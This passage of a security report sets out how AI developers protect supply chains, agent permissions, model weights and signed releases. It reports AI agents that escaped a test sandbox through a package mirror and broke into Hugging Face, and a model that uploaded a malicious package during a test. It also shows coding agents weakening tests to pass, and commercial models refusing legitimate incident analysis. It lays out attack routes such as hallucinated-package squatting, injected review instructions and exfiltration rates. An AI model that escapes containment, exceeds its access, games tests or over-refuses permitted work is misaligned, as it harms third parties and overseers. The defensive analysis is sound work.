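A coding agent may rely on a package that does not exist, because language models produce plausible text and a plausible package name may not be registered to anyone. Usually the installation fails and the agent tries something else. An attacker can exploit this by asking popular models ordinary programming questions, noting which false names recur, and publishing malware under those names on PyPI. An agent that later invents one of the names and tries to install the package will install the malware.

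Most of the controls above are weak against this attack. The attacker can register the name months in advance, so a waiting period expires before anyone installs the package. A lock file records the hash of the malicious file because there was never a genuine one. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, so a new name is easy to overlook. The internal mirror works because a request for an unknown package fails, and a person has to decide whether to add it. That person should find the package through the website of the project it claims to belong to, rather than rely on the agent's description.

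They should also ask whether the company needs the package at all. On 11 May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral AI, a French model developer, along with more than 170 infected JavaScript packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* explains that its own software was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. Agents make it easier to do without a package, since they can take minutes to write a short function that a programmer might once have imported. The company then has to maintain that function itself, so this suits simple tasks but not, for example, encryption.

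### Reviewing more code than people can read

Suppose the company's agents change 3,000 lines a day and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. Reading everything would take ten hours a day, so the reviewer will start to skim, and the record will still show that a person approved each change.

It is better to decide in advance which changes need a close reading. These include changes to the list of packages, the build process, the handling of credentials, the cleaning of training data and the scoring of answers. The files involved are usually a small part of the total, but a single altered line in them can expose the weights or change what the model learns. If they account for 5% of 3,000 lines changed each day, the reviewer has 150 lines to read, which takes half an hour. Automated tests and scanners can handle most of the rest, with a person reading a random sample.

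A coding agent should not be able to edit the tests in the same change as the code they check, or it may make a failing test pass by weakening it. A second model can review the code and will often find ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor substitute for a person on sensitive files. The two models may miss the same problems, and an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing model in a code comment. The engineer who asked the agent for a change counts as its author along with the agent, so somebody else has to review and approve it.

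### Narrow permissions for agents

LiteLLM's agents needed to read code and propose changes, but their platform held a token that could rewrite any repository and remove the company's security rules. The agents did nothing wrong in October, but anyone who broke into the platform could do everything the token allowed. An attacker might also get access to such a token by planting instructions in a web page or bug report that an agent reads.

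The company should give each agent its own account, which can only propose changes and only in one repository. People approve the changes, and the agent has no access to the release process. Each task gets a new credential that expires when the task ends. The build service should withhold its secrets from unapproved changes. Otherwise an agent, or an intruder using its account, could propose a script that prints the secrets, much as the October attacker did.

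Agents should also work on temporary machines that can reach the internal mirror and the code repository but not the open internet. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a security test, and that 15 systems had installed the package. The company said a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, and it believes the incident would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended.

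## Protecting the training environment and the weights

A stolen password or a malicious package does little damage on a machine that can't reach anything valuable. To steal the invented company's weights, a thief has to take over an employee's account, get from there to the training machines, find a credential that opens the storage, and send out 140 GB before anyone stops the transfer. The company can put an obstacle at each step, and even one that only slows the thief down is useful if it also sets off an alarm.

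### From a stolen login to the storage

Stealing an employee's login is often the easiest way into the training environment. A fake login page can capture a password and even a code from a phone, but a passkey or physical security key works only with the genuine site, so everyone should have to use one. Malware on a laptop can still take over a session after the employee has logged in. The training systems should therefore accept connections only from laptops that the company manages and can cut off remotely, which means researchers can't work from their own computers.

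An intruder who controls a laptop will look for more valuable machines, and can probe the training cluster directly if every machine on the network can contact every other. The company should put office work, the processing of outside data and training on separate networks, and block all connections between them except those on a short list. People would enter the training network through a single gateway that records each session.

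Intruders also search for secrets, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to log in to each other. These often end up in scripts, configuration files and chat messages. A secrets manager is a service that gives each job a credential just before the job starts and cancels the credential afterwards, which leaves much less for intruders to find. The company should also search its 50,000 examples for credentials, because customers sometimes paste a password into a support request, and the model could later repeat it to somebody else.

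A cluster is a group of machines that scheduling software, often Kubernetes, runs as one system. Someone who gains administrator rights on one machine can usually read the credentials of every job running there. Jobs that open outside files should therefore run on different machines from jobs that load the weights. The company can also set the scheduler to reject any job that would have administrator rights on its machine. Engineers sometimes need those rights to fix a fault, so the company can grant them for an hour at a time.

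The weights should have their own storage account, separate from the data, as the Profile recommends in PS.1.3. Only the training and evaluation services should be able to read it, and only from inside the training network, so that a key stolen by malware won't work from elsewhere. Nobody should be able to overwrite or delete a checkpoint for its first 30 days. Storage rules can't protect copies on researchers' laptops, where *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says some developers still keep weights.

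Encryption at rest stores the weights on disk in scrambled form. This protects them from someone who steals a disk or buys one that the provider failed to erase. It doesn't stop an intruder with a valid login, because the storage service unscrambles the file for anyone with permission to read it. The company can keep the decryption key in a separate service with its own permissions, so a thief needs access to both the file and the key.

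### How long 140 GB takes to leave

Model weights are unusually large for secrets, so a limit on outbound traffic sets a minimum time for stealing them over a network. Transferring 140 GB of weights takes about 31 hours at 10 megabits a second and about 130 days at 100 kilobits a second.

That calculation assumes that the thief sends the file as it is, through one connection. Both assumptions can fail:

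| Limit on each route | 140 GB, one route | Compressed to 35 GB, one route | Compressed to 35 GB, ten routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 10 megabits a second | 31 hours | 8 hours | 47 minutes |
| 100 kilobits a second | 130 days | 32 days | 3 days |

A thief could shrink the weights file to about a quarter of its size by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The copy would be slightly worse than the original but still worth stealing. If the company limits outgoing data separately for each machine or connection, the thief can split the file across several of them, so the limit has to apply to the total data leaving the network, including traffic from the storage service.

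Legitimate bulk transfers are harder to handle. If the company backs up a 140 GB checkpoint to a second cloud provider every week, it needs an exception to the limit, and a thief who can redirect the backup gets the whole model at full speed. Each exception should cover one file and one destination, expire after use, and require two people's approval.

The company in the example has another weakness. Its base model is already public, so a thief needs to steal only what fine-tuning changed. If the company trained a 400 MB adapter, a thief could copy it out in about nine hours even at 100 kilobits a second. A traffic limit therefore protects a model trained from scratch much better than it protects an adapter for a public model.

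The limit also restricts how many customers the machines can serve at once. An assistant that sends each user 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, uses 1,600 bits a second per user. A limit of 100 kilobits a second would allow about 60 simultaneous users, and 10 megabits a second would allow about 6,000. A low limit suits a training cluster, which mostly sends out scores and logs, but a busy public service needs a higher one.

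Slowing a theft helps only if somebody notices it in time. A company that reviews its logs once a month could miss a three-day transfer. The logs should record logins, secrets issued, jobs started, reads of the weights and the amount of data leaving. Each entry should go at once to a separate account where the cluster's administrators cannot edit it. Otherwise an intruder who gains administrator access can delete the evidence. Somebody also has to receive the alerts at night and at weekends.

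### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face that began with a malicious dataset shows how quickly an attacker can get past several of these obstacles. The attackers were AI agents running on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for material that would help them solve the test.

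Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents got in. The company's servers automatically process the datasets that users upload, and the malicious dataset exploited two features that could run code, one for datasets with their own loading program and one for templates in a configuration file. From the processing machine, the agents gained control of the underlying computer, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and entered several internal clusters over a weekend.

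OpenAI says the compromise happened between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran code on 41 dataset-processing workers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They also obtained the equivalent of administrator rights over one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face published its timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. According to an outside summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the timeline reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, including 7,677 on the 11th, an average of one every 11 seconds.

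Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. On 16 July it was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected. It found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (user applications hosted on the site), and it verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The statement about packages is stronger, because a search for evidence of tampering can miss it. Anyone who had kept the hashes of their own models could check them without relying on Hugging Face.

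Hugging Face discovered the break-in through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The system connected several signals that might have looked minor separately. Staff then used AI agents to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, so the credentials in the log never left the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face recommends having an open-weight model ready to run in-house before an incident.

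Afterwards the company closed both entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the exposed credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It set stricter rules for what can run on its clusters. A severe alert now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which matters because the agents spread over a weekend.

OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June one of its monitoring tools detected agents probing the research network. Staff traced this to the security test, and the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken over the internal mirror that supplied software packages to the test machines. They took it offline, removed a password that many test jobs shared, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents began using the mirror to reach the internet again, through a different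 flaw. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and informed Hugging Face on the 20th.

Other developers can learn most from the mirror, because it was there partly as a security measure. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked a direct attempt to reach the internet, but every agent could contact the mirror, which had its own connection. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls this a classic failure of isolation and says designers should assume that something will eventually escape from a sandbox. That seems right, although the agents' speed left defenders less time than a human intruder would have. Removing the mirror's internet connection would close this route, but staff would then have to load new packages onto it from another machine.

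The invented company already opens strangers' datasets on a machine that stores no passwords and has no network connection, so an attacker would gain little from a malicious dataset. Its on-call engineer should also have the authority to stop any job without asking permission. The engineer should use that authority whenever an agent turns up outside its assigned environment, because restarting a test takes only a few hours of computing.

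### Using the weights without being able to copy them

All these obstacles are meant to stop people who should not be on the training network. But some thieves will be employees, or will have taken over an employee's account, so the company also needs to limit what authorised users can do.

A developer can protect the weights by giving people access to them only through an interface. Amazon advised at the 2024 workshop that people don't need direct access. A researcher sends a prompt, a test or a training job and gets back text, scores or the name of a new checkpoint. The program behind the interface loads the weights, and the researcher's account has no permission to read the files. The interface should offer only the functions that people need. If it returns any table of numbers on request, a patient user could download the model piece by piece. Even a good interface cannot prevent distillation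 from the model's answers.

Most fine-tuning work fits such an interface. Researchers who study how a model works internally will find it more restrictive, because they constantly write small programs to inspect the model's intermediate calculations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most dangerous models, would put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines that run only code that staff have tested and signed. It would ban interactive coding inside them. If testing and signing took two hours, a researcher who used to try ten changes a day, each depending on the last, could try four. The draft allows quick experiments elsewhere on the protected network, but without direct access to the weights.

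Exporting the weights, changing who can read them and using the keys that decrypt them should all require two people. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person's part works alone. This is stronger than a setting on an administration page, which an administrator can switch off, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October. The requirement delays researchers when the second person is asleep or on holiday. A small company could limit these delays by requiring two people only for exports and permission changes, which might happen a few times a month.

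#### Confidential computing

Encryption on the disk ends when a job starts, because a GPU needs the actual numbers to calculate with. At that point an administrator of the machine, including one who works for the cloud provider, may be able to read the weights from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware in the processor to keep the data out of the administrator's reach during the calculation. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want, it works roughly like this:

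1. Each GPU contains a secret key that its software cannot read out.
2. When the GPU starts, it computes hashes of its internal software and signs them with that key.
3. The company's key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved versions.
4. If they match, the server releases the key to the weights in a form that only this GPU can use.
5. The weights travel to the GPU in encrypted form, and the GPU decrypts them inside its own protected memory.
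6. The GPU encrypts anything it sends to another GPU or back to the host computer.

Current chips offer only part of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that the protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs partly depends on a protected area in the host's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Commercial systems are also not designed to stop physical attacks, in which somebody opens the machine and tampers with the chips. Confidential computing can't stop approved code from leaking the weights. An attacker might even combine operations that are harmless separately, which current chips cannot detect. One remedy is to permit only a small set of larger routines that staff have checked in combination, but developers would find these harder to write and change.

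A company that rents GPUs has a lot to gain from confidential computing, because it otherwise has to trust every administrator at the provider. The drawbacks are that data moves in and out of the GPU more slowly, and engineers can't use debugging tools that read the GPU's memory. These drawbacks are acceptable for a finished model that serves customers. During development, when faults are common, the company may prefer to use ordinary machines at a provider it trusts.

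#### Buildings

Someone with physical access to the machines can remove a disk, attach a device or tamper with a chip. An ordinary data centre relies on guards, locked cages and cameras. The SL5 draft goes much further, borrowing from the US government's rules for rooms where staff handle intelligence secrets. It calls for walls that block radio signals and sound, double-door entrances that admit one authorised person at a time, a ban on windows and wireless devices, and at least two authorised people present at all times. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets.

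Researchers would have to leave their phones outside and could not work from home on anything connected to the protected network. The draft permits remote offices, but each would need the same construction. The invented company can't impose any of this on its cloud provider, but it can ask for the provider's independent security audits and choose a data centre where other customers' staff have no access to the machines.

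### RAND's five security levels

These controls range from a passkey to a shielded building, and few organisations need all of them. The best-known guide to how much protection is enough is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues from the US research institute RAND and a security company now called Irregular. According to Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, the researchers identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated how feasible each was for different classes of attacker. They then defined five levels of security, each based on the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop.

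| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | Main measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Prompt updates, sound logins, basic access rules |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption, regular testing by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies, few people with access, hardened interfaces, a programme against insider threats |
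| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware protection for weights in use; much stricter control of sites, staff and suppliers |
| SL5 | The same states' top priorities | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks, physical limits on outbound traffic, specialised hardware |

The levels are judgements about likely outcomes, and nobody can measure them directly. A company might adopt every measure in the SL3 row and still lose its weights to a criminal group because one engineer misconfigured the storage. Nevo and colleagues described attackers by the people, time and money involved, and those estimates need revising after July 2026. If agents can carry out 17,600 actions in five days with nobody directing them, an attack that once needed ten experienced people may soon need one person and a budget for computing. A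 developer that chose SL2 because it did not expect organised criminals to attack it should reconsider.

The invented company could reasonably aim for SL2 and add the cheaper SL3 measures, such as keeping few copies of the weights and requiring two people for exports. SL5 would cost far more than the company's model is worth.

### Where the leading developers stand

Developers do not publicly state which RAND level they have reached, as the speaker in *Security* observed. Anthropic has published more than most developers. In May 2025 it said it had put more than 100 security controls around its strongest model at the time, including two-person approval for access to the weights and an early version of limits on outbound traffic. It aimed to withstand criminal groups and most other attackers, but not states that specifically targeted it. That goal is close to SL3, although Anthropic used its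 own scale.

Readers can learn little about the security of weights from outside assessments. After the July incident, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Neither task is a test of whether someone could steal OpenAI's weights. A full public report on such a test would help attackers, but an assessor could publish the security level a developer had reached without the details.

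Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is a clear recent sign that a leading developer considers its own protection inadequate for that model. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic would require a higher standard of security and alignment for the next generation than it had at the time, and needed the delay mainly to improve both. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific security incident prompted the decision. The security work has to come before pretraining because the new weights are worth stealing as soon as training produces a useful checkpoint.

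Anthropic is also transferring more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). An earlier reorganisation focused more directly on security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that about 150 product engineers had joined the security, reliability and privacy teams while product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old work. This condition is useful for any company because the effort ends when the criteria are met, not on a fixed date.

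#### Work towards SL5

The SL5 draft comes from a non-profit task force founded in March 2025, whose technical group includes engineers from the leading AI companies. The task force thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of the draft. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch the protection on within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1, from March 2026, therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and new chip features, because a developer that waits until it has a model worth a billion-dollar theft will be too late to influence the chips that run it.

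The outbound limit is among the draft's most disruptive requirements. Each Weight Enclave would have a physical cap on the data leaving it, so that weights stay inside even if every other measure fails. People would carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted disks. Some developers spread a training run over several data centres that constantly exchange weight updates. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the limit may make this infeasible. They speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning could exchange updates once a day by disk.

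They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. They say the best available methods for detecting malicious content in outside data are insufficient against a sophisticated attacker. In an essay for the think tank IFP, some of the people who worked on the RAND report propose a national effort in the United States to reach SL5. Because the attackers at this level are governments, government involvement looks hard to avoid.

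### What strict security costs and what it protects

The strongest reason for strict security is that a theft is permanent. A company can't recall a copied model the way it can cancel a stolen password, and the thief can remove the model's safeguards and run it indefinitely. The theft also saves the thief the work of catching up. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Stealing the best model could close that gap in a day or two.

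The same figures support an objection. If rivals will build something as good within a year, the secret loses much of its value in that time, while the delays to research continue. These delays affect safety research too, since studying a model's internals is one of the tasks that enclaves slow the most. A developer that accepts the delays alone may also fall behind one that doesn't. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

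This objection is convincing against applying the strictest rules everywhere, but less so against applying them to a few systems. Most researchers can do most of their work on smaller or older models whose theft would matter less. The SL5 draft follows this approach by reserving its tightest controls for machines with direct access to the most dangerous weights. Many SL2 and SL3 measures, such as passkeys and short-lived credentials, hardly slow anybody down once in place. A developer should also consider that an intrusion can stop research for weeks while staff rebuild machines and replace credentials.

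Protecting the weights does not protect other valuable secrets, such as the techniques and know-how that make models better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds 44 ways to steal these insights. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A traffic limit that holds back 140 GB for months would not delay a one-page description of a better training method. A rival would still need the data and computing power to use that method, so stolen weights are quicker to exploit.

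If a developer publishes its model, preventing theft of the weights matters only until the release. The invented company can then drop the outbound limit on its weights, although it still has to protect the customers' words in its training examples. It cannot relax its control over who can change the files, because an intruder who replaces the model reaches everyone who downloads it afterwards, including other developers who build on it. After the release, the company should spend less on controlling who can read the weights and more on controlling who can write to the storage, approve a release or log in to its account on the model hub.

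## Signing models and recording how they were made

Somebody who downloads the invented company's model can't tell who could write to its storage or approve the release. The company can sign the files and provide a signed record of how it made them, though the record's value depends heavily on who or what wrote it.

### Signing a 140 GB release

Suppose the release has 28 weight files of 5 GB each and six small files, including the tokenizer, the configuration and the chat template. The company does the first four of these steps and the user does the last:

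1. A program computes the hash of each of the 34 files.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, which is only a few kilobytes long.
3. The company signs the manifest. One signature covers all 140 GB, because a change to any file would change its hash.
4. The company publishes the manifest and signature alongside the model.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

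The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that OMS keeps the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's files stay unchanged and can have any format. Users can also verify only part of a release, according to the slides for OpenSSF's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* (2025). This helps when a repository contains the same model in several formats.

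The manifest should list every file that affects what the model does. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights. An attacker can then add a hidden instruction to the chat template without changing a signed file. The user's software should also reject any unlisted file, such as an extra Python script.

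Signing adds little delay if the software hashes the data as it arrives. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured this with 140 GB of data. The download took 37 minutes with or without hashing. Hashing afterwards took another 20 minutes because the test machine had to reread the whole model from a fairly slow disk.

The company should sign its checkpoints as well as the release, and verify each checkpoint before resuming training from it, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. Otherwise an intruder could alter a checkpoint while training is interrupted, and the company would later sign a model trained from the altered copy.

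### Sigstore and the signer's identity

A traditional signature requires a company to keep a private key secret for years, and anyone who steals the key can sign in the company's name. Hugging Face has offered signing with such keys, but few uploaders used it. The Google paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) suggests that managing the keys was too much work.

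Sigstore, a free signing service, uses keys that are valid for only a few minutes. The release engineer or the training service logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The signing program signs the manifest and discards the key. Sigstore then records the signing in a public append-only log. The log shows the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so users can still verify the signature years later.

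Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but a thief can still take over the account. Its log would record a rogue insider's signature like any other, so the log helps only if somebody at the company watches it and reacts to unexpected signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore goes too far in claiming that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model as if the company had signed it.

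Users have to know whose signature to expect. To verify a model, the user enters the signer's identity and the service that confirms it, and if the user copies both from the page of a counterfeit model, the counterfeit will pass verification. *Caleta* (2026) makes the same point about hashes, which are only as trustworthy as the source of the expected value. The company should therefore publish its signing identity on its own website.

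### Changing one byte

Suppose an attacker who can write to the download page changes one byte in the seventeenth weight file. The table shows what the user's software finds and how the attacker might respond.

| What the attacker does | File hashes | Signature on the manifest | Signer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes one byte of the weights | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Also writes the new hash into the manifest | Pass | Fail | Not reached |
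| Signs the new manifest from another account | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Signs it from the release engineer's stolen account | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Puts back the company's previous release, with its old signature | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Deletes the signature | Nothing to compare with | Missing | Missing |

The last three rows show why the verification policy matters as much as the cryptography. Against the stolen account, users have to rely on the company noticing an unexpected entry in the log. Putting back the previous release is dangerous if the company replaced it because of a flaw. Kliukovkin recommends checking the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version. The software must also refuse to load a model whose signature is missing, because if it only displays a warning, an attacker can get past verification by deleting the signature file.

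### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's model hub, Kaggle, automatically signed each uploaded model with the uploader's identity, so authors did not have to change how they worked. Automatic signing is probably the best way to get many authors to sign, but it protects a model only after it is uploaded. If someone swaps the weights on the author's machine before then, the hub signs the swapped weights.

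A signature identifies the publisher, who may not have made the model. For example, NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature lets a user confirm that NVIDIA published this copy. The user still has to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's original, or compare its hashes with Meta's.

There seems to be no published count of how many users verify model signatures, but indirect evidence suggests few do. Kliukovkin notes that enforcement is still manual on the servers that download and run models. Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern of hash or origin checks in code that used flagged models. In ordinary software, *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 test and release automation files edited by AI agents and found that only 23 mentioned a signature verifier. Many of those files may have had nothing to verify, so the figure only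 roughly indicates how rare verification is.

The invented company can set an example with little effort by putting the verification command at the top of its download page and preventing its own assistant from starting if verification fails.

### Provenance and SLSA's levels

The company can record where a model came from using in-toto, an open format for signed statements about the steps of a supply chain. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the parts of a statement. The subject is the artefact, identified by its hash. The predicate is the claim about the artefact, and a label gives the type of claim. For the company's release, the subject would be the 34 files, and the predicate would give the hashes of the base model, the dataset, the training script and the container image.

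SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard such a record is to forge. It has three levels for builds above the starting point of having no record:

- At level 1, a record exists. The company's training script could write it, but an engineer could also edit it.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. The company would need a training service that signs for it.
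- At level 3, the service also isolates each build and keeps its signing key out of reach of the code it runs. Even the engineer who started the training could not forge the record.

The higher levels are hard to reach for training. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that runs are long and hard to isolate, that engineers often do steps by hand, and that many training programs accept new data or code partway through a run. The service would also need GPUs, which ordinary software builds rarely use. Fine-tuning on 50,000 examples with one fixed script is a much easier case than pretraining, so the company could reasonably aim for level 2.

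#### Google's internal system

SLSA is based on Binary Authorization for Borg, a set of controls within Google. Borg is the software that runs programs in Google's data centres, and the controls let a program run there only if the record of how it was built satisfies a policy. The policy requires that more than one person reviewed the code, that an approved system built the program, and that the record identifies all the source code. This prevents one employee, or an intruder who has taken over one employee's account, from putting altered code into production. Google published SLSA in 2021 so that others could use the same approach.

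In April 2024 Google was still extending the system to models. A signed record would tie each model to the account of the program that trained it, so Google could detect an insider who overwrote the weights. Google also kept a catalogue in which every version of a model or dataset had a unique identifier, an owner, a location and a hash. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe three ways to collect the rest of the information:

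- The libraries that load data and save checkpoints can log what they do, but they miss files that a program opens in some other way.
- Storage logs capture every file access, but it is hard to work out which accesses belonged to which model.
- A sandbox can block any file that the training job did not declare in advance. This gives the most reliable record, but only if every team uses it.

They found it difficult to add such records to existing training workflows, so a small company has an advantage if it starts early. They also left open how detailed the records should be. A dataset's name takes only one line, but checking whether a particular example was in the dataset requires a hash of every example. The company already has those hashes from collecting its data.

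### Systems that enforce or create the records

A record of how a model was made offers protection only if a program requires it before proceeding. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that every model, dataset and package must pass before training or release. The producer supplies signed claims about the training, including its data, code, settings and hardware. Other claims cover the release, such as its file format, whether it contains custom code, and scan results. The gate checks the signatures, scans the files, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact.

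In their example, a team downloads a model with no signature, in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, and the team can convert the model to a safer format or obtain the missing evidence. The design is sensible, but few models currently come with signed training claims, so a strict gate would quarantine nearly everything, and staff might get used to approving exceptions. The gate also cannot verify that a properly signed claim is true.

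Atlas and AIBoMGen address that weakness by having something other than the producer write the record. Atlas, an Intel prototype, uses confidential computing. It adds the hashes of the inputs and outputs to the hardware's signed statement about the software and stores the result in a tamper-evident log. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) tested Atlas by fine-tuning two small language models.

AIBoMGen relies on a locked-down training service instead of special hardware. Users upload data, a model and settings, but cannot run their own code. The service trains the model, hashes everything and signs a bill of materials. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) accept that developers lose freedom this way, because anyone able to run code on the service could falsify its records.

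| System | Results so far | What remains untested or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' gate | None; the paper sets out a test plan | Everything, including delays and false alarms |
| Atlas | Training took less than 8% longer in preliminary tests | Attestation of GPUs; training spread over several machines |
| AIBoMGen | Detected unauthorised changes to all artefacts; overhead "negligible" | Language models; it supports only classification and regression in TensorFlow |
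| Kliukovkin's check for model servers | Hashing during download added under 0.1% | The cost of checking signatures; the project had not yet adopted the design |

None of these results shows that the approach works for a model with 70 billion parameters on many GPUs. Atlas's 8% is encouraging, but a large run spends most of its time on GPU work that the prototype does not attest. AICert, another system that Vandendriessche and colleagues review, is closer to what the invented company needs. It uses a security chip to tie a fine-tuning run's settings and dataset hashes to the finished weights, though only inside one ready-made container.

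### AI bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what is in a product, while provenance also describes how somebody made it. When researchers discover a flaw in a library or dataset, a company with a complete list can find every affected model in minutes. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with ordinary software and now have fields for AI:

| Subject | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
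| Model | Type, intended domain, hyperparameters (training settings) | Task, architecture, learning approach |
| Origin | Links to the datasets used for training and testing | Datasets, and the models it descends from |
| Data | Size, collection process, known bias, personal information | Contents, sensitivity, who is responsible for it |
| Results and limits | Metrics, limitations, safety risk assessment | Performance metrics, technical limitations, ethical considerations |

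Both formats can also record suppliers, versions and hashes. Most of the AI fields are optional, so a file can be valid and still leave out the training data.

Governments ask for some of this information. NIST's Profile recommends tracking the provenance of a model and its components, including training libraries and pipelines. US federal agencies may still require a software bill of materials from their suppliers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of many digital products to prepare one, covering at least the components the product uses directly. A list limited to those components could include the base model but omit its training data.

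Even a company that wants a complete list will struggle to produce one. The invented company can describe its own 50,000 examples, but for the base model it can only copy what the publisher disclosed. Much of the work is still manual, and *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) reports that tools for producing standard AI bills of materials automatically remain scarce. Some tools compile the list from a model's page on Hugging Face, so any errors or omissions by the uploader carry over to the list. The list also goes out of date whenever somebody changes a component.

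Chaudhuri and colleagues question whether a separate AI bill of materials is necessary, since signed provenance and a model's documentation could provide the same information. For a small company, the best approach is to generate the bill of materials from the provenance records, because two documents maintained by hand will soon become inconsistent.

### Five attacks against four measures

The table assumes that users check everything the company publishes.

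| Attack | Hash | Signature | Provenance | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps a file after release | Exposes it, if the expected hash came from a safe place | Exposes it | Exposes it, if signed and tied to the file's hash | Exposes it, if signed and includes file hashes |
| A thief signs with a stolen key | Helps only users who kept an earlier hash of the same release | Passes; a public log may reveal it later | Exposes it, if a separate service signs the record | No help |
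| An attacker poisons the data before approval | Passes | Passes | Passes, but later identifies the affected models | Passes; also identifies them, if it lists the dataset |
| The producer lies about the training | Passes | Shows who made the claim | Exposes it only if the producer could not write the record | Repeats the lie |
| An intruder tampers with the training run | Passes | Passes | Exposes undeclared inputs, unless the intruder controls what writes the record | May reveal a bad component |

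Signatures work well against changes made after release, but none of the four measures detects poisoned data. Provenance helps most against false claims and tampered builds, though in both rows the result depends on who can write the record. A company with limited time should therefore move record-keeping out of its engineers' control before adding more fields.

### Can an outsider verify the stated data and code?

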